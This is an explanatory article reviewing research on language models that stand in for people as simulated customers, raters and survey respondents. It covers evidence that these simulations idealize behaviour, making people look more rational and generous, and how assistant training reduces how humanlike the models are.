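# What goes wrong when idealized simulated people replace real users, annotators and survey respondents

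## How language models are used in place of people

A simulated person is a language model prompted or trained to produce what a human would say or do. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Companies, researchers and some governments now use simulated people in place of real ones as customers who try out a new service chatbot, raters who judge its answers, survey respondents, and citizens who react to a policy before it is announced.

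Simulated people are fast and cheap to use, but they tend to be more reasonable, more patient and more alike than the people they replace. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to learn. A company that only wants to know whether its booking form works loses little if every simulated customer is polite, but it would learn almost nothing from those customers about how its chatbot copes with furious ones.

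### How a simulated person is made

To make a simulated person, a researcher picks a model, tells it whom to play, puts it in a situation and records a reply.

Developers build a language model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given the first half of an angry product review, a base model will write a plausible second half, including insults and spelling mistakes, because its training text contained many such reviews. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions followed well, on ratings that humans or other models give its answers, and on rewards for correct answers.

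Most simulated people run on post-trained models. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 models playing a customer, and only four of them had extra training for imitating people. A model trained to be helpful and correct therefore usually has to play someone who may be neither. Post-training can change how humanlike a model's behaviour is, but Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, points out that it makes a model better at conversation and is not a statistical correction that makes its answers match those of a population.

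The persona prompt is the text that tells the model whom to play. Some prompts give little detail. Aaru, a startup that sells simulated survey panels, assigns each simulated person an age, income, zip code, gender and other traits, according to Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*. Other prompts are much more detailed. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe how about 1,000 members of the polling firm's panel sat for in-depth interviews starting in autumn 2025, so that a model could answer new questions based on what each member had said. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study of simulated copies of particular individuals, covers the whole range: a full persona, a summary of it, demographic traits alone, and an empty persona that gives no information about the individual.

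Next, the model needs a situation. In a survey this is just the question, but in a conversation the model also needs a goal. In τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, each task gives the simulated user a short instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle under certain constraints. (Agents are AI systems that can act as well as talk, for instance by changing a booking.) The simulated user then exchanges messages with the agent, and at the end a program checks whether the airline's or shop's database is in the right state.

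At each step of a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next word and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a less likely word. The same prompt can therefore yield different replies, but Madden warns against treating a hundred replies as a hundred people. A model that plays a 30-year-old Midwestern farmer imitates what such a person might say, based on its training text, rather than picking a real farmer at random. The variety in its replies also depends a good deal on the temperature, which the researcher can change.

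Simulated respondents sometimes show no variety at all. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models choose between gambles in place of people. They gave each problem to some of the models 15 to 33 times, once for every human who had faced it. But when they told the models to reason step by step before answering, the models gave the same answer on every repeat in a random set of 1,000 problems. The extra simulated respondents added no information, so they stopped repeating the problems.

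### Four uses, and the decisions that rest on them

To test an agent, developers need someone to talk to it. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to work through τ-bench's 165 tasks with an agent. A simulated user needs only computing time, and a developer can rerun the whole test after every change. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users as the dominant way to scale up such tests, with examples from customer service, programming, clinical diagnosis and social interaction. MatrAIx's *Simulate Before Reality* offers simulated users for testing chatbots, websites and apps, and advertises 8.3 billion personas. The scores help developers decide whether an agent is ready for real customers and which of two versions is better. Developers also train agents on simulated users, and those agents learn whatever works on the simulated users.

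Simulated annotators replace the people who rate a model's answers. Much post-training relies on preference data, which are records of which of two answers a rater liked better. A developer can pay people to make these comparisons or have a model make thousands of them overnight. These ratings matter more than a test score because they shape the assistant itself. If simulated annotators overrate a certain style of answer, the next assistant will produce more of it. Developers seldom publish what share of their preference data comes from models, so it is hard to tell how common the practice is. Models play a similar role in agent tests, where Zhou and colleagues note that simulated users serve both as conversation partners and as judges of the agent's performance.

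A silicon sample is a set of simulated survey respondents. Each persona prompt usually includes the demographic traits of a real or typical person. Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and it has spread quickly. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a review in which silicon sampling accounts for 34% of the papers on language models and surveys. People use the method mostly to save money. In *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (AM 920 The Answer), a machine-learning researcher writes that one survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars to put a ten-minute questionnaire to 1,000 people.

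Businesses have adopted simulated respondents faster than pollsters have. Research Live's *Researchers predict synthetic responses will dominate in coming years* describes a survey of 3,198 market researchers in 14 countries, conducted by the survey software company Qualtrics for its 2025 trends report. In it, 69% said they had used synthetic responses in the past year. The figure comes from a vendor and probably includes some very light use. The investments are easier to interpret. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the startup Simile reached a valuation of $2 billion in July 2026. Simile's clients include Deloitte and CVS Health, an American pharmacy chain and insurer. Aaru's clients include Accenture, McDonald's and Bayer.

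CVS used 400,000 simulated consumers to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Real patients miss doses because they forget, have doubts, run short of money or dislike the side effects. Simulated patients who understood the doctor's advice and always followed it would not have this problem, so the value of the exercise depends on how well the model reproduces patients who don't follow the advice.

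Pollsters are more cautious. Gallup is testing Simile's method but will not use simulated responses for its published population estimates. Marlar and Ritter think the responses could be useful for trying out questionnaires and anticipating reactions before a full study. Pew Research Center is stricter. According to its *Q&A* with Courtney Kennedy, its head of methods, Pew has experimented with simulated respondents to learn about them but reports only what real people tell it.

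In policy work, simulated populations mainly save time. In Government Transformation's interview *Permission to go*, Ben Warner, a former Downing Street official who co-founded the simulation company Electric Twin, recalls working on the British prime minister's plan for a green industrial revolution. He says the team had no survey data for many questions, and there was never time to collect any. Even so, the article calls Whitehall "a hard sell" for his product. Political parties are another possible market. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed a researcher who studies when campaigns can rely on focus groups of simulated voters.

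It is unclear how many governments have gone beyond trials. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes simulations of how rural voters might react to climate legislation, or a neighbourhood to a zoning reform, but names no agency that runs them. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026) presents Echo, a working tool that lets public officers test messages on simulated citizens before release. As an example of what can go wrong, it cites a British stay-at-home poster from January 2021. The drawings showed women cleaning, teaching and minding children while the one man sat on a sofa, and the public argued about gender roles instead of the virus. A simulated citizen can catch a mistake like that only by taking the message in a way its writers did not intend, so one who cooperatively looks for the intended meaning will miss it.

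### Idealization and the errors it resembles

Both examples show idealization, a systematic shift of simulated behaviour away from what real people do and towards what is rational, informed, cooperative or socially approved. Economists met this problem long before language models. Liu and colleagues recount that, from Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill onwards, economists built theories and policies on the assumption of a rational actor, until psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in the 1970s how regularly people depart from it. This rational actor came to be known as *homo economicus*, and in 2023 the economist John Horton named the simulated version *homo silicus*.

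Idealization is only one way for a simulation to go wrong, and the remedies differ. Tigre and Souto split the error in a simulated average into three parts:

*real average − simulated average = error from the wrong mix of people + error from the wrong answers + noise*

Suppose a company wants to forecast demand for a new household product. Young city dwellers make up 30% of its real customers, and 40% of them would buy the product, compared with 20% of everyone else. Real demand is therefore 26%. In the simulated panel, young city dwellers make up 50%, and 60% of them say they would buy. The rest of the panel matches real customers, at 20%, so the forecast is 40%. Reweighting the panel to the real mix of customers lowers the forecast to 32%. The remaining six-point error is there because the simulated city dwellers say they would buy more often than real ones would.

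Noise is random variation from one run to the next. It shrinks with the square root of the number of replies, so four times as many simulated shoppers halve it. With 400,000 shoppers, almost no noise is left and the result looks very precise, but it is still six points too high. Idealization is a systematic error of this kind, so a bigger panel doesn't reduce it.

Not every wrong answer from a simulated person is idealized. Tigre and Souto cite Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that models trained on human feedback lean towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated, higher-income and nonreligious Americans. A simulated panel with that lean has the wrong average opinion, but a liberal opinion is not in itself more rational or more cooperative than a conservative one. In practice, this kind of bias is hard to separate from idealization, because social groups differ in what they approve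 of.

Real people also idealize themselves when they answer questions. Roytburg retells an example from Ned Koh, co-founder of Aaru. The consultancy EY surveyed 3,600 people in 30 countries, and 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents' death. Koh says only 20% to 30% actually do. When Aaru's simulated respondents answered the same survey, roughly 40% said they would. This is a single question chosen by someone with a product to sell, so it cannot show how often simulated people beat a survey. It does show that a simulation can be wrong about what people say and closer to right about what they do. Anyone comparing simulations with "real people" has to specify which of these they mean.

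### Levels, spread and effects

A simulation can also be right in one respect and wrong in another. For example, 20 out of 100 real customers of an online shop might find something to complain about when parcels arrive on time, and 50 when they arrive late.

A simulation has level fidelity if simulated people show a behaviour as often as real people do, which here means 20 complaints after a punctual delivery and 50 after a late one. It has effect fidelity if simulated people change their behaviour as much as real people do when the situation changes, which here means 30 more complaints when the parcel is late. One simulated panel might produce 20 complaints after punctual deliveries and 25 after late ones. That matches the level for punctual deliveries but misses most of the effect. Another might produce 5 and 35. Its customers are idealized, because they complain too little in both cases,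 but the effect of lateness is right. The second panel would badly mislead a manager who has to staff the complaints desk, but it would be better than the first for deciding whether a faster courier is worth the money.

Spread is how much people differ from one another. The 20 complaints might come from the same 20 customers every time, while the other 80 never write in. A simulation in which every customer complains about one order in five has the same average but no spread. The manager would then see no reason to find out who those 20 are and what they want. Simulations can also exaggerate differences, and both errors can occur in the same survey. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for the Pew Research Center that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups but also made some answers look nearly universal.

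In each use, the difference between simulated and real people matters when it changes the conclusion someone draws. Suppose a developer tests two chatbots on simulated customers, and the first resolves 90% of cases and the second 80%. With real customers, the figures would be 75% and 65%. She would pick the better chatbot and underestimate how often it fails. But if the first chatbot leads because simulated customers never lose their temper, it could do worse than the second with real customers, in which case she would have picked the wrong one.

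## Gambles and gifts: models predict people who are too rational and too generous

Choices between two gambles are a convenient test for idealization because anyone can calculate what a perfectly rational player would choose, and psychologists have recorded what real players choose. The choices13k dataset contains 13,006 problems of this kind. At least 15 people answered each problem five times, and the dataset gives the share of answers that went to each gamble. Liu and colleagues compared the human answers with those of five language models on the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave players feedback.

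### Choosing between gambles

Their standard of rational play was expected value, the average payoff from playing a gamble many times. It equals the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability.

Most people take a certain $3 over an 80% chance of $4, even though the gamble has a higher expected value (0.8 × $4 = $3.20). If the same amounts are losses, most people take the gamble, even though its expected loss is larger than the certain loss of $3. Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a loss is likely. With small probabilities both tendencies reverse, so the same person may buy a lottery ticket and an insurance policy.

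Expected value is a stricter standard of rationality than economists usually apply, because they allow a rational person to dislike risk. Someone who takes the sure $3 because she needs it for the bus has made no mistake. This hardly matters for checking a simulation, where the test is whether simulated people take the $3 as often as real people do.

Liu and colleagues gave the models three tasks. A model had to predict what one participant would choose, or estimate what proportion of participants would choose each gamble, or make the choice itself in a participant's place. It answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The results were similar across the three tasks. For predictions about one participant, made with step-by-step reasoning, the correlations were as follows (1 means that two sets of choices go together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated):

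| | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Real people | 0.48 | – |

GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always follow expected value when they choose, but real people follow it only loosely. When GPT-4o chose in a participant's place, its choices had a 0.90 correlation with expected value, so they were almost as rational as the choices it predicted people would make.

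GPT-4o's predictions still correlated better with real choices (0.61) than expected value alone did (0.48). The model must therefore have captured something about where people depart from expected value, but it predicted far too few departures.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were less rational but no more human. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with expected value fell to 0.41, and its correlation with real choices fell slightly, to 0.60. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 psychological models to its answers. In the one that fit best, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes weighed probabilities sensibly and sometimes treated a 1% chance the same as a 99% chance, which is not how people misjudge probabilities.

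When a model reasoned, it gave only one answer per problem, so it could only forecast that everyone or no one would take a gamble that perhaps 70% of people took. Liu and colleagues also calculated the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the forecast share and the real one. Among the four models that answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning improved the correlation for all four but raised this error for three (for Llama 3 70B, from 0.11 to 0.16). The exception was GPT-4o, which gave only one answer per problem even without reasoning.

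Liu and colleagues tried persona prompts, which gave the decision maker a demographic profile, and got much the same results. When they asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational than those it made about humans, and closer to what humans had actually chosen.

### Why the error is hard to see

People often don't notice how rational simulated people's answers are, and a second experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests why.

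It builds on a 2017 study by Jern and colleagues, in which participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of sweets. The chosen group always contained a sweet called X. Participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. For example, someone who takes X and gives up both A and B probably likes X more than someone who gives up only A.

Psychologists describe this inference in two steps. The first formula says how a roughly rational person chooses. If *U* is the total value that the person puts on a group of sweets, then

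*p(choice | values) = exp(U of the chosen group) / sum of exp(U) over all groups on offer*

The person usually takes the group she values most, but sometimes takes another, especially if the two are close. An observer sees only the choice and wants to know the values, so the second formula, Bayes' rule, turns the first around:

*p(values | choice) = p(choice | values) × p(values) / p(choice)*

Here *p(values)* is what the observer believed beforehand, and *p(choice)* is how likely the choice was overall. Suppose the observer thinks that X is worth either 1 or 3 to the person, with equal probability, and that A and B are worth 1 each. If the person takes X over A, the probability that X is worth 3 rises from 50% to 64%. If the person takes X over A and B together, it rises to 73%.

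People's rankings correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with this kind of calculation. People thus interpret others' choices as if those choices were rational, although their own are not very rational.

The language models made the same assumption. GPT-4 Turbo could not rank 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had each model compare all 1,081 pairs and ranked the choices by wins. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.87 in a version that replaced the sweets with electric shocks, which was harder because taking one shock instead of two is weak evidence of which shock someone minds least.

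This matters for anyone who checks a simulation by asking people whether it seems realistic. A developer might show her colleagues transcripts of simulated customers, which they would compare with the customers they expect. If they expect customers to be more rational than real ones are, an idealized customer will look right to them. To find the error, she has to compare the simulated customers with a record of what real customers did.

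However, this is an inference from two separate results. Nobody in the study judged whether the simulated gamblers seemed human. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict the choices in choices13k, so a human forecaster might have done no better than GPT-4o. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people make a milder version of the same error. People correctly predict when others will avoid or seek risk, but underestimate how strongly they will do so.

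### Giving money away

Economists measure kindness with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a second player. A purely selfish dictator keeps everything. The second player can't reject the split or retaliate, so the gift reflects only how the dictator weighs her own interest against someone else's.

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions from 108 dictator-game experiments in 12 countries. They gave each set to GPT-4 and asked it to imagine 1,000 people in that experiment's country and estimate how many would make each choice. GPT-4 therefore forecast a whole population in one reply, whereas a silicon sample would have simulated 1,000 dictators one by one. For an American experiment with ten $1 bills in an envelope,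 it estimated that about 200 people would keep everything, 350 would leave half, and 50 would leave it all.

Most of the experiments (94) used the standard game described above. Real dictators gave away 30.6% of the money on average, close to the 28.3% in a review of 616 experiments. GPT-4 forecast 42.4%, and its forecasts were too high in 74 of the 94 experiments.

The average gives a poor idea of what went wrong. For 41 of the experiments, Capraro and colleagues also knew how many people had given each amount:

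| Dictators who gave | Real share | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Some other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that gifts cluster at nothing, half and everything, but it got the size of each group wrong. Its largest error was predicting two and a half times as many people giving everything away as actually did. Those extra 13 people in every hundred would by themselves raise average giving by 13 percentage points, about the same as GPT-4's total overestimate of 12 points. Lowering every predicted gift by 12 points would correct the average, but the predictions would still be wrong for almost everyone.

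GPT-4 also predicted too few equal splits, so it did not simply make everyone fairer. This finding is less certain than the others. Elsewhere in the same paper, GPT-4's forecast for equal splits in standard games is 23.6%, close to the real figure. The version published a year later, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models* (2025), adds GPT-4o and finds that both models underestimate self-interest and overestimate altruism, but its abstract no longer lists equal splits among the errors.

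GPT-4 did better at predicting how people respond to a change in the rules. In eight experiments where dictators could also take money from the other player, it correctly predicted that fewer people would give anything than in the standard game. But it predicted that average giving would fall only to 17.6%, whereas real dictators on average took money, for a giving rate of −16.7%. GPT-4 predicted roughly half of the real drop.

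In six more experiments, dictators had to give everything or nothing, and only the verb in the instructions varied. When the generous option was to "boost" the other player, 5% of real people chose it, and when the selfish option was to "steal", 29% declined to steal. GPT-4 predicted 36.8% and 55%. Both predictions were at least 26 points too high, but the predicted difference between the two verbs, 18 points, was not far from the real difference of 24. GPT-4 missed most of the differences between the other verbs.

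People overestimate generosity too. *Humans expect generosity* reports an experiment in which participants guessed what dictators would give. The most common guess was an equal split, and only about 10–15% of participants in most conditions expected a dictator to give nothing, although about a third of dictators do. GPT-4's forecast of 22.3% was closer. But people seldom expected anyone to give more than half, while GPT-4 predicted that a fifth of dictators would give away everything. Human judges would probably find GPT-4's selfish dictators believable but question the ones who give everything away.

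### Gambles after reasoning models

Since GPT-4 and GPT-4o, developers have trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and are particularly good at mathematics. For gambles, these models mostly predict people who are even more excessively rational, as we would expect if step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o's simulated gamblers too rational.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 language models and 360 Americans. They did not ask the models to imitate anyone, so the results show how the models choose by default. The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost exactly as expected value prescribes, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was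 0.14, much lower than the 0.48 in choices13k, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people depart from expected value.

The conversational models were less rational than the reasoning models but not much more human. The closest match to people, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42. Conversational models changed their answers more than people did when the two gambles swapped places or when the wording turned gains into losses. So avoiding reasoning models isn't enough to get realistic simulated gamblers.

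Ge and colleagues also compared different versions of the same open models. Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model after ordinary assistant training and like a reasoning model after training in mathematics, so mathematical training probably causes the split between the two kinds of model.

It is less clear what the rational models lack. Ge and colleagues summarized each player's choices with four numbers: one for taste for risk, one for how the player weighs probabilities, and two for how reliably the player picks the preferred option, among gains and among losses. People (0.87 and 0.79) and GPT-5.1 (0.87 and 0.81) were nearly identical on the first two numbers but differed in reliability. On a scale capped at 1,000, GPT-5.1 scored 1,000 for gains and 802 for losses, while people scored 96 and 0.01. On this reading, people share GPT-5.1's preferences but choose between losses almost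 at random. But with a more traditional version of the same model, people appeared strongly averse to risk and very poor at weighing probabilities. Ge and colleagues also pooled all 360 participants, so choices that look random could come from individuals who waver or from two groups who firmly disagree. A simulation would have to reproduce these in quite different ways.

More recent models behave similarly. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often various models chose a gamble over a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took 99% of the gambles with the higher expected value and 3% of those with the lower one, compared with 97% and 6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 84% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, took 83% and 54%. When the two options had the same expected value, GPT-5.2 gambled only 28% of the time. It therefore has some dislike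 of risk, but this determines its choice only when the expected values are equal, whereas real people dislike risk enough to turn down gambles with the higher expected value.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models are more rational than others across model families and sizes, and that they maximize expected gains unless told to do something else. But when the researchers induced an emotion in the models, the reasoning models' choices shifted in the same direction as people's do, and more faithfully than other models' choices. The effect fidelity of reasoning models could therefore be improving while their level fidelity gets worse.

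Two studies fit the pattern less well. One is *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), in which people and models bet on coloured boxes. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek followed expected value almost mechanically. But every model distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as more likely than they were and unlikely events as less likely. GPT-4o mini and Gemini avoided risk more than people did, and the other models sought it more.

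Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, contradict Liu and colleagues more directly. They put 16 classic questions from psychology to 12 models from 2023 and 2024, 100 times each. Ten questions tested beliefs, for instance whether someone neglects base rates or expects a run of heads to end. Bigger and newer models answered these more rationally, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten. The other six tested preferences, including attitudes to risk, and bigger and newer models gave more humanlike answers to them. Claude 2 gave humanlike answers to one of the six, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

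By this account, Claude 3 Opus should have been a decent stand-in for a human gambler, but Liu and colleagues found that it wasn't. There are at least two possible reasons. Bini and colleagues used famous questions, some in Kahneman and Tversky's own wording, and a large model has probably read many explanations of how people answer them. Few texts discuss any particular one of the 9,831 gambles in choices13k. The required answer format also put the choice before the explanation, so the models probably chose before doing any arithmetic. If either reason is right, a good result on textbook questions is weak evidence that a simulation will work on new ones.

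Training on real choices may help, but models trained this way still use expected value to explain what people choose. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), models learned to predict the choices in choices13k and wrote out their reasoning. They appealed to expected value in 6,495 problems and to people's neglect of it in ten. Expected value does predict human choices to some extent, but it doesn't explain the choices that depart from it.

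### Guessing what other people will guess

Gambles involve only one person. In the beauty contest, players have to predict each other. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. (The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.)

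If everyone picked at random, the average would be 50 and the best guess about 33. But if everyone works this out, the average will be 33 and the best guess 22. Economists call someone who takes *k* such steps a level-*k* player, and her guess is 50 × (2/3)^*k*. With unlimited steps the guess reaches 0, the game's equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing her number alone. Real players stop early. Their first guesses in the original experiments averaged about 37, less than one step from 50.

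Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had language models play the game against opponents described to them in words. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says they repeated 16 classic experiments with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that the models typically guessed about 18, which corresponds to two and a half steps of reasoning. Against real people, who average 37, the winning number is about 25, so the models lost because they reasoned too many steps ahead.

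The models did adjust their guesses to their opponents in the right direction, guessing close to 0 against people at a game theory conference and much higher against first-year students. But they failed to identify the safe choice in a game with only two players. Two-thirds of the average is then always closer to the lower number, so a player who picks 0 cannot lose.

Earlier models had the opposite problem. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50, which takes no steps of strategic reasoning. Typical models went from less strategic than people to more strategic within about two years. A model from in between might have guessed 37 and seemed to simulate people very well.

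The average guess would not have been enough to judge the models anyway, because people differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. Teo tried to recreate this variety with six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, changing the temperature, the framing and other settings. A higher temperature spread the guesses out around a single level, but it did not produce a group in which some players take no steps, some take one and a few take three. The spread can therefore look right on a chart even though the simulated players all reason in the same way.

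### Does the generosity last?

The newer evidence is more mixed for cooperation than for gambles. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, had copies of the same model play games with each other and compared the results with those of human players. Nearly all the models did better than people in games where players gain by coordinating. In one such game, the group's payoff depends on the lowest effort any player makes, and the models consistently chose high effort. The models did worse than people when success required taking turns.

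In the study's strategic games, most models scored as less rational than people. The scoring partly explains the apparent conflict with the findings above. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by betraying the other, and the benchmark counts betrayal as rational, so a model that cooperates too much gets a low rationality score. Generosity can't explain why the models also seldom beat people at the beauty contest, but many of them were older or small, such as Vicuna 13B, and may have been too weak to reason through the game.

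Teo's models were also too cooperative. In his public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and can put some into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the giver loses 0.6 and the group receives 1.6. Real players start by contributing about half and give less as the rounds go on. The Qwen models' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size, and did not drop in the last round, when a selfish player can stop giving without causing others to give less later.

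Other models simulate people who are too selfish. Teo describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games. Cooperation differed 48-fold between the most and least cooperative models, and in games with a known end, models stopped cooperating in the last round. He also cites studies in which reasoning models contributed less to the common pot than other models. Switching to a reasoning model may therefore replace simulated people who are too generous with ones who are too selfish.

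Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found a similar range in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A selfish and perfectly rational proposer offers as little as possible, while people usually offer much more. Some models came close to the rational offer, some offered about as much as people do, and some offered more than half.

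The difference can be just as large between two ordinary assistants in the same experiment. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models evaluated a fictional Person X and could then share a few cents with them. In one condition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet condemned Person X more harshly than people did and gave 0 cents every time. GPT-4o also condemned Person X but shared 15 cents, and overall gave much more than people. A researcher who switched from GPT-4o to Claude in this condition would therefore have gone from simulated people who gave too much to ones who gave nothing. In the other condition, both models gave more than people.

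## How assistant training makes models less like people

Training in mathematics made a Qwen model gamble more rationally, but gambles are a small part of human behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions across hundreds of psychology experiments, including economic games, memory tests and judgments about grammar. The post-trained versions were almost always worse at predicting what people did.

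### Measuring likeness to people

The dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session, with the instructions and every response in order. In one transcript, a participant told to press E if a word exists in English and R if it doesn't presses R for "bunkpunk" and "westscheme", but also mistakenly presses R for "seaplane".

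"Seaplane" does exist, so a good simulation has to expect some mistakes. Binz and colleagues gave a model the transcript up to each response and recorded how much probability the model assigned to what the participant did next. The negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over responses, and a lower score means a better fit:

*The model gives the real response a probability of 0.8: −ln 0.8 = 0.22*

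*The model gives the real response a probability of 0.2: −ln 0.2 = 1.61*

The measure, on which lower scores are better, penalizes confident errors heavily. If a participant gets four words out of five right, a model that gives the correct answer a 99% probability every time scores 0.93 on average, and a model that gives it 80% scores 0.50. The less certain model fits this person better, although the other would do better on an English test.

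Binz and colleagues compared models using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. Instruction-tuned models fitted people worse than their base models did by an average *d* of 0.11, reasoning models by 0.14, and models trained to process images by 0.07. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so newer assistants lose more of what their base models learned about people.

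These average effects are small. Psychologists conventionally call even a *d* of 0.2 small. If the scores follow bell curves, a *d* of 0.14 means that a randomly picked score from the reasoning model is worse than one from the base model about 54% of the time. But the effect appears in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, in nearly every direct comparison and with different prompt formats. These models all have public weights. Outsiders can't run the same test on GPT or Claude because their base models are not public.

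### Less human-like is not the same as idealized

A high negative log-likelihood shows that a model gave low probability to the real responses, but it doesn't show which responses the model made more likely. For example, a simulated person who answers at random would score badly without being idealized.

The losses were largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics. In reasoning tasks, people take shortcuts and make predictable errors, and Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites these tendencies. That would be idealization, although they do not report whether the models lean towards correct answers when they mispredict people. Idealization explains the psycholinguistic losses less well, because some of those tasks ask people what word comes to mind when they read another, and no answer is more rational or socially approved. Post-training moves a model away from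 imitating human text, which is enough to explain the worse fit on these tasks.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides the best evidence linking assistant training to worse predictions of human decisions. The study had 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to trust a seller again. The base model's predictions correlated better with the real decisions in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's did in 22.

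But the post-trained models beat the base models 61 to 32 in the first round of the bargaining game, before losing 82 to 4 from the second round on. They also won 57 to 14 on games that people played only once. In those games, their predictions correlated more strongly with the game-theoretic equilibrium than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28), and people's choices also correlated fairly strongly with it (0.62). Post-training thus moved predictions towards equilibrium play, which helps when people play that way. In later rounds people bluff, retaliate and return favours. Shapira and colleagues measured the shift towards equilibrium in the single-round games but did not measure which way the errors went in later rounds, so idealization is a plausible but untested explanation for the losses there.

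Post-trained models also beat base models 62 to 28 on single gambles, even though assistants predict that people will follow expected value far more closely than they do. An assistant can make this error and still predict gambles better than a base model that makes poor use of the payoffs. The result is harder to reconcile with Binz and colleagues, who found that post-trained models did worse in every domain. One possible reason for the difference is that a Psych-201 transcript includes everything the participant has done so far, so most predictions resemble those in the later rounds of a game.

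### Less varied output

A model whose answers vary too little will look less human even if its most likely answer is the one people usually give. Binz and colleagues checked whether this alone explains their result. If post-training only reduced variation, a model's most likely response would stay the same and would match the human response as often as before. It matched less often, so post-training also makes models worse at predicting which response people will give.

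Lost variety still does some of the harm, as Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, show with 20 datasets and 45 models. A model had to predict how a group of people would split between the possible answers to a question. Its score is

*100 × (1 − error of the model's prediction / error of predicting an even split)*

If 70% of people say yes, an even split is 20 points off. A model that predicts 80% is 10 points off and scores 50, and one that predicts 90% scores 0. (In practice, Hu and colleagues average the lower error over a whole dataset.)

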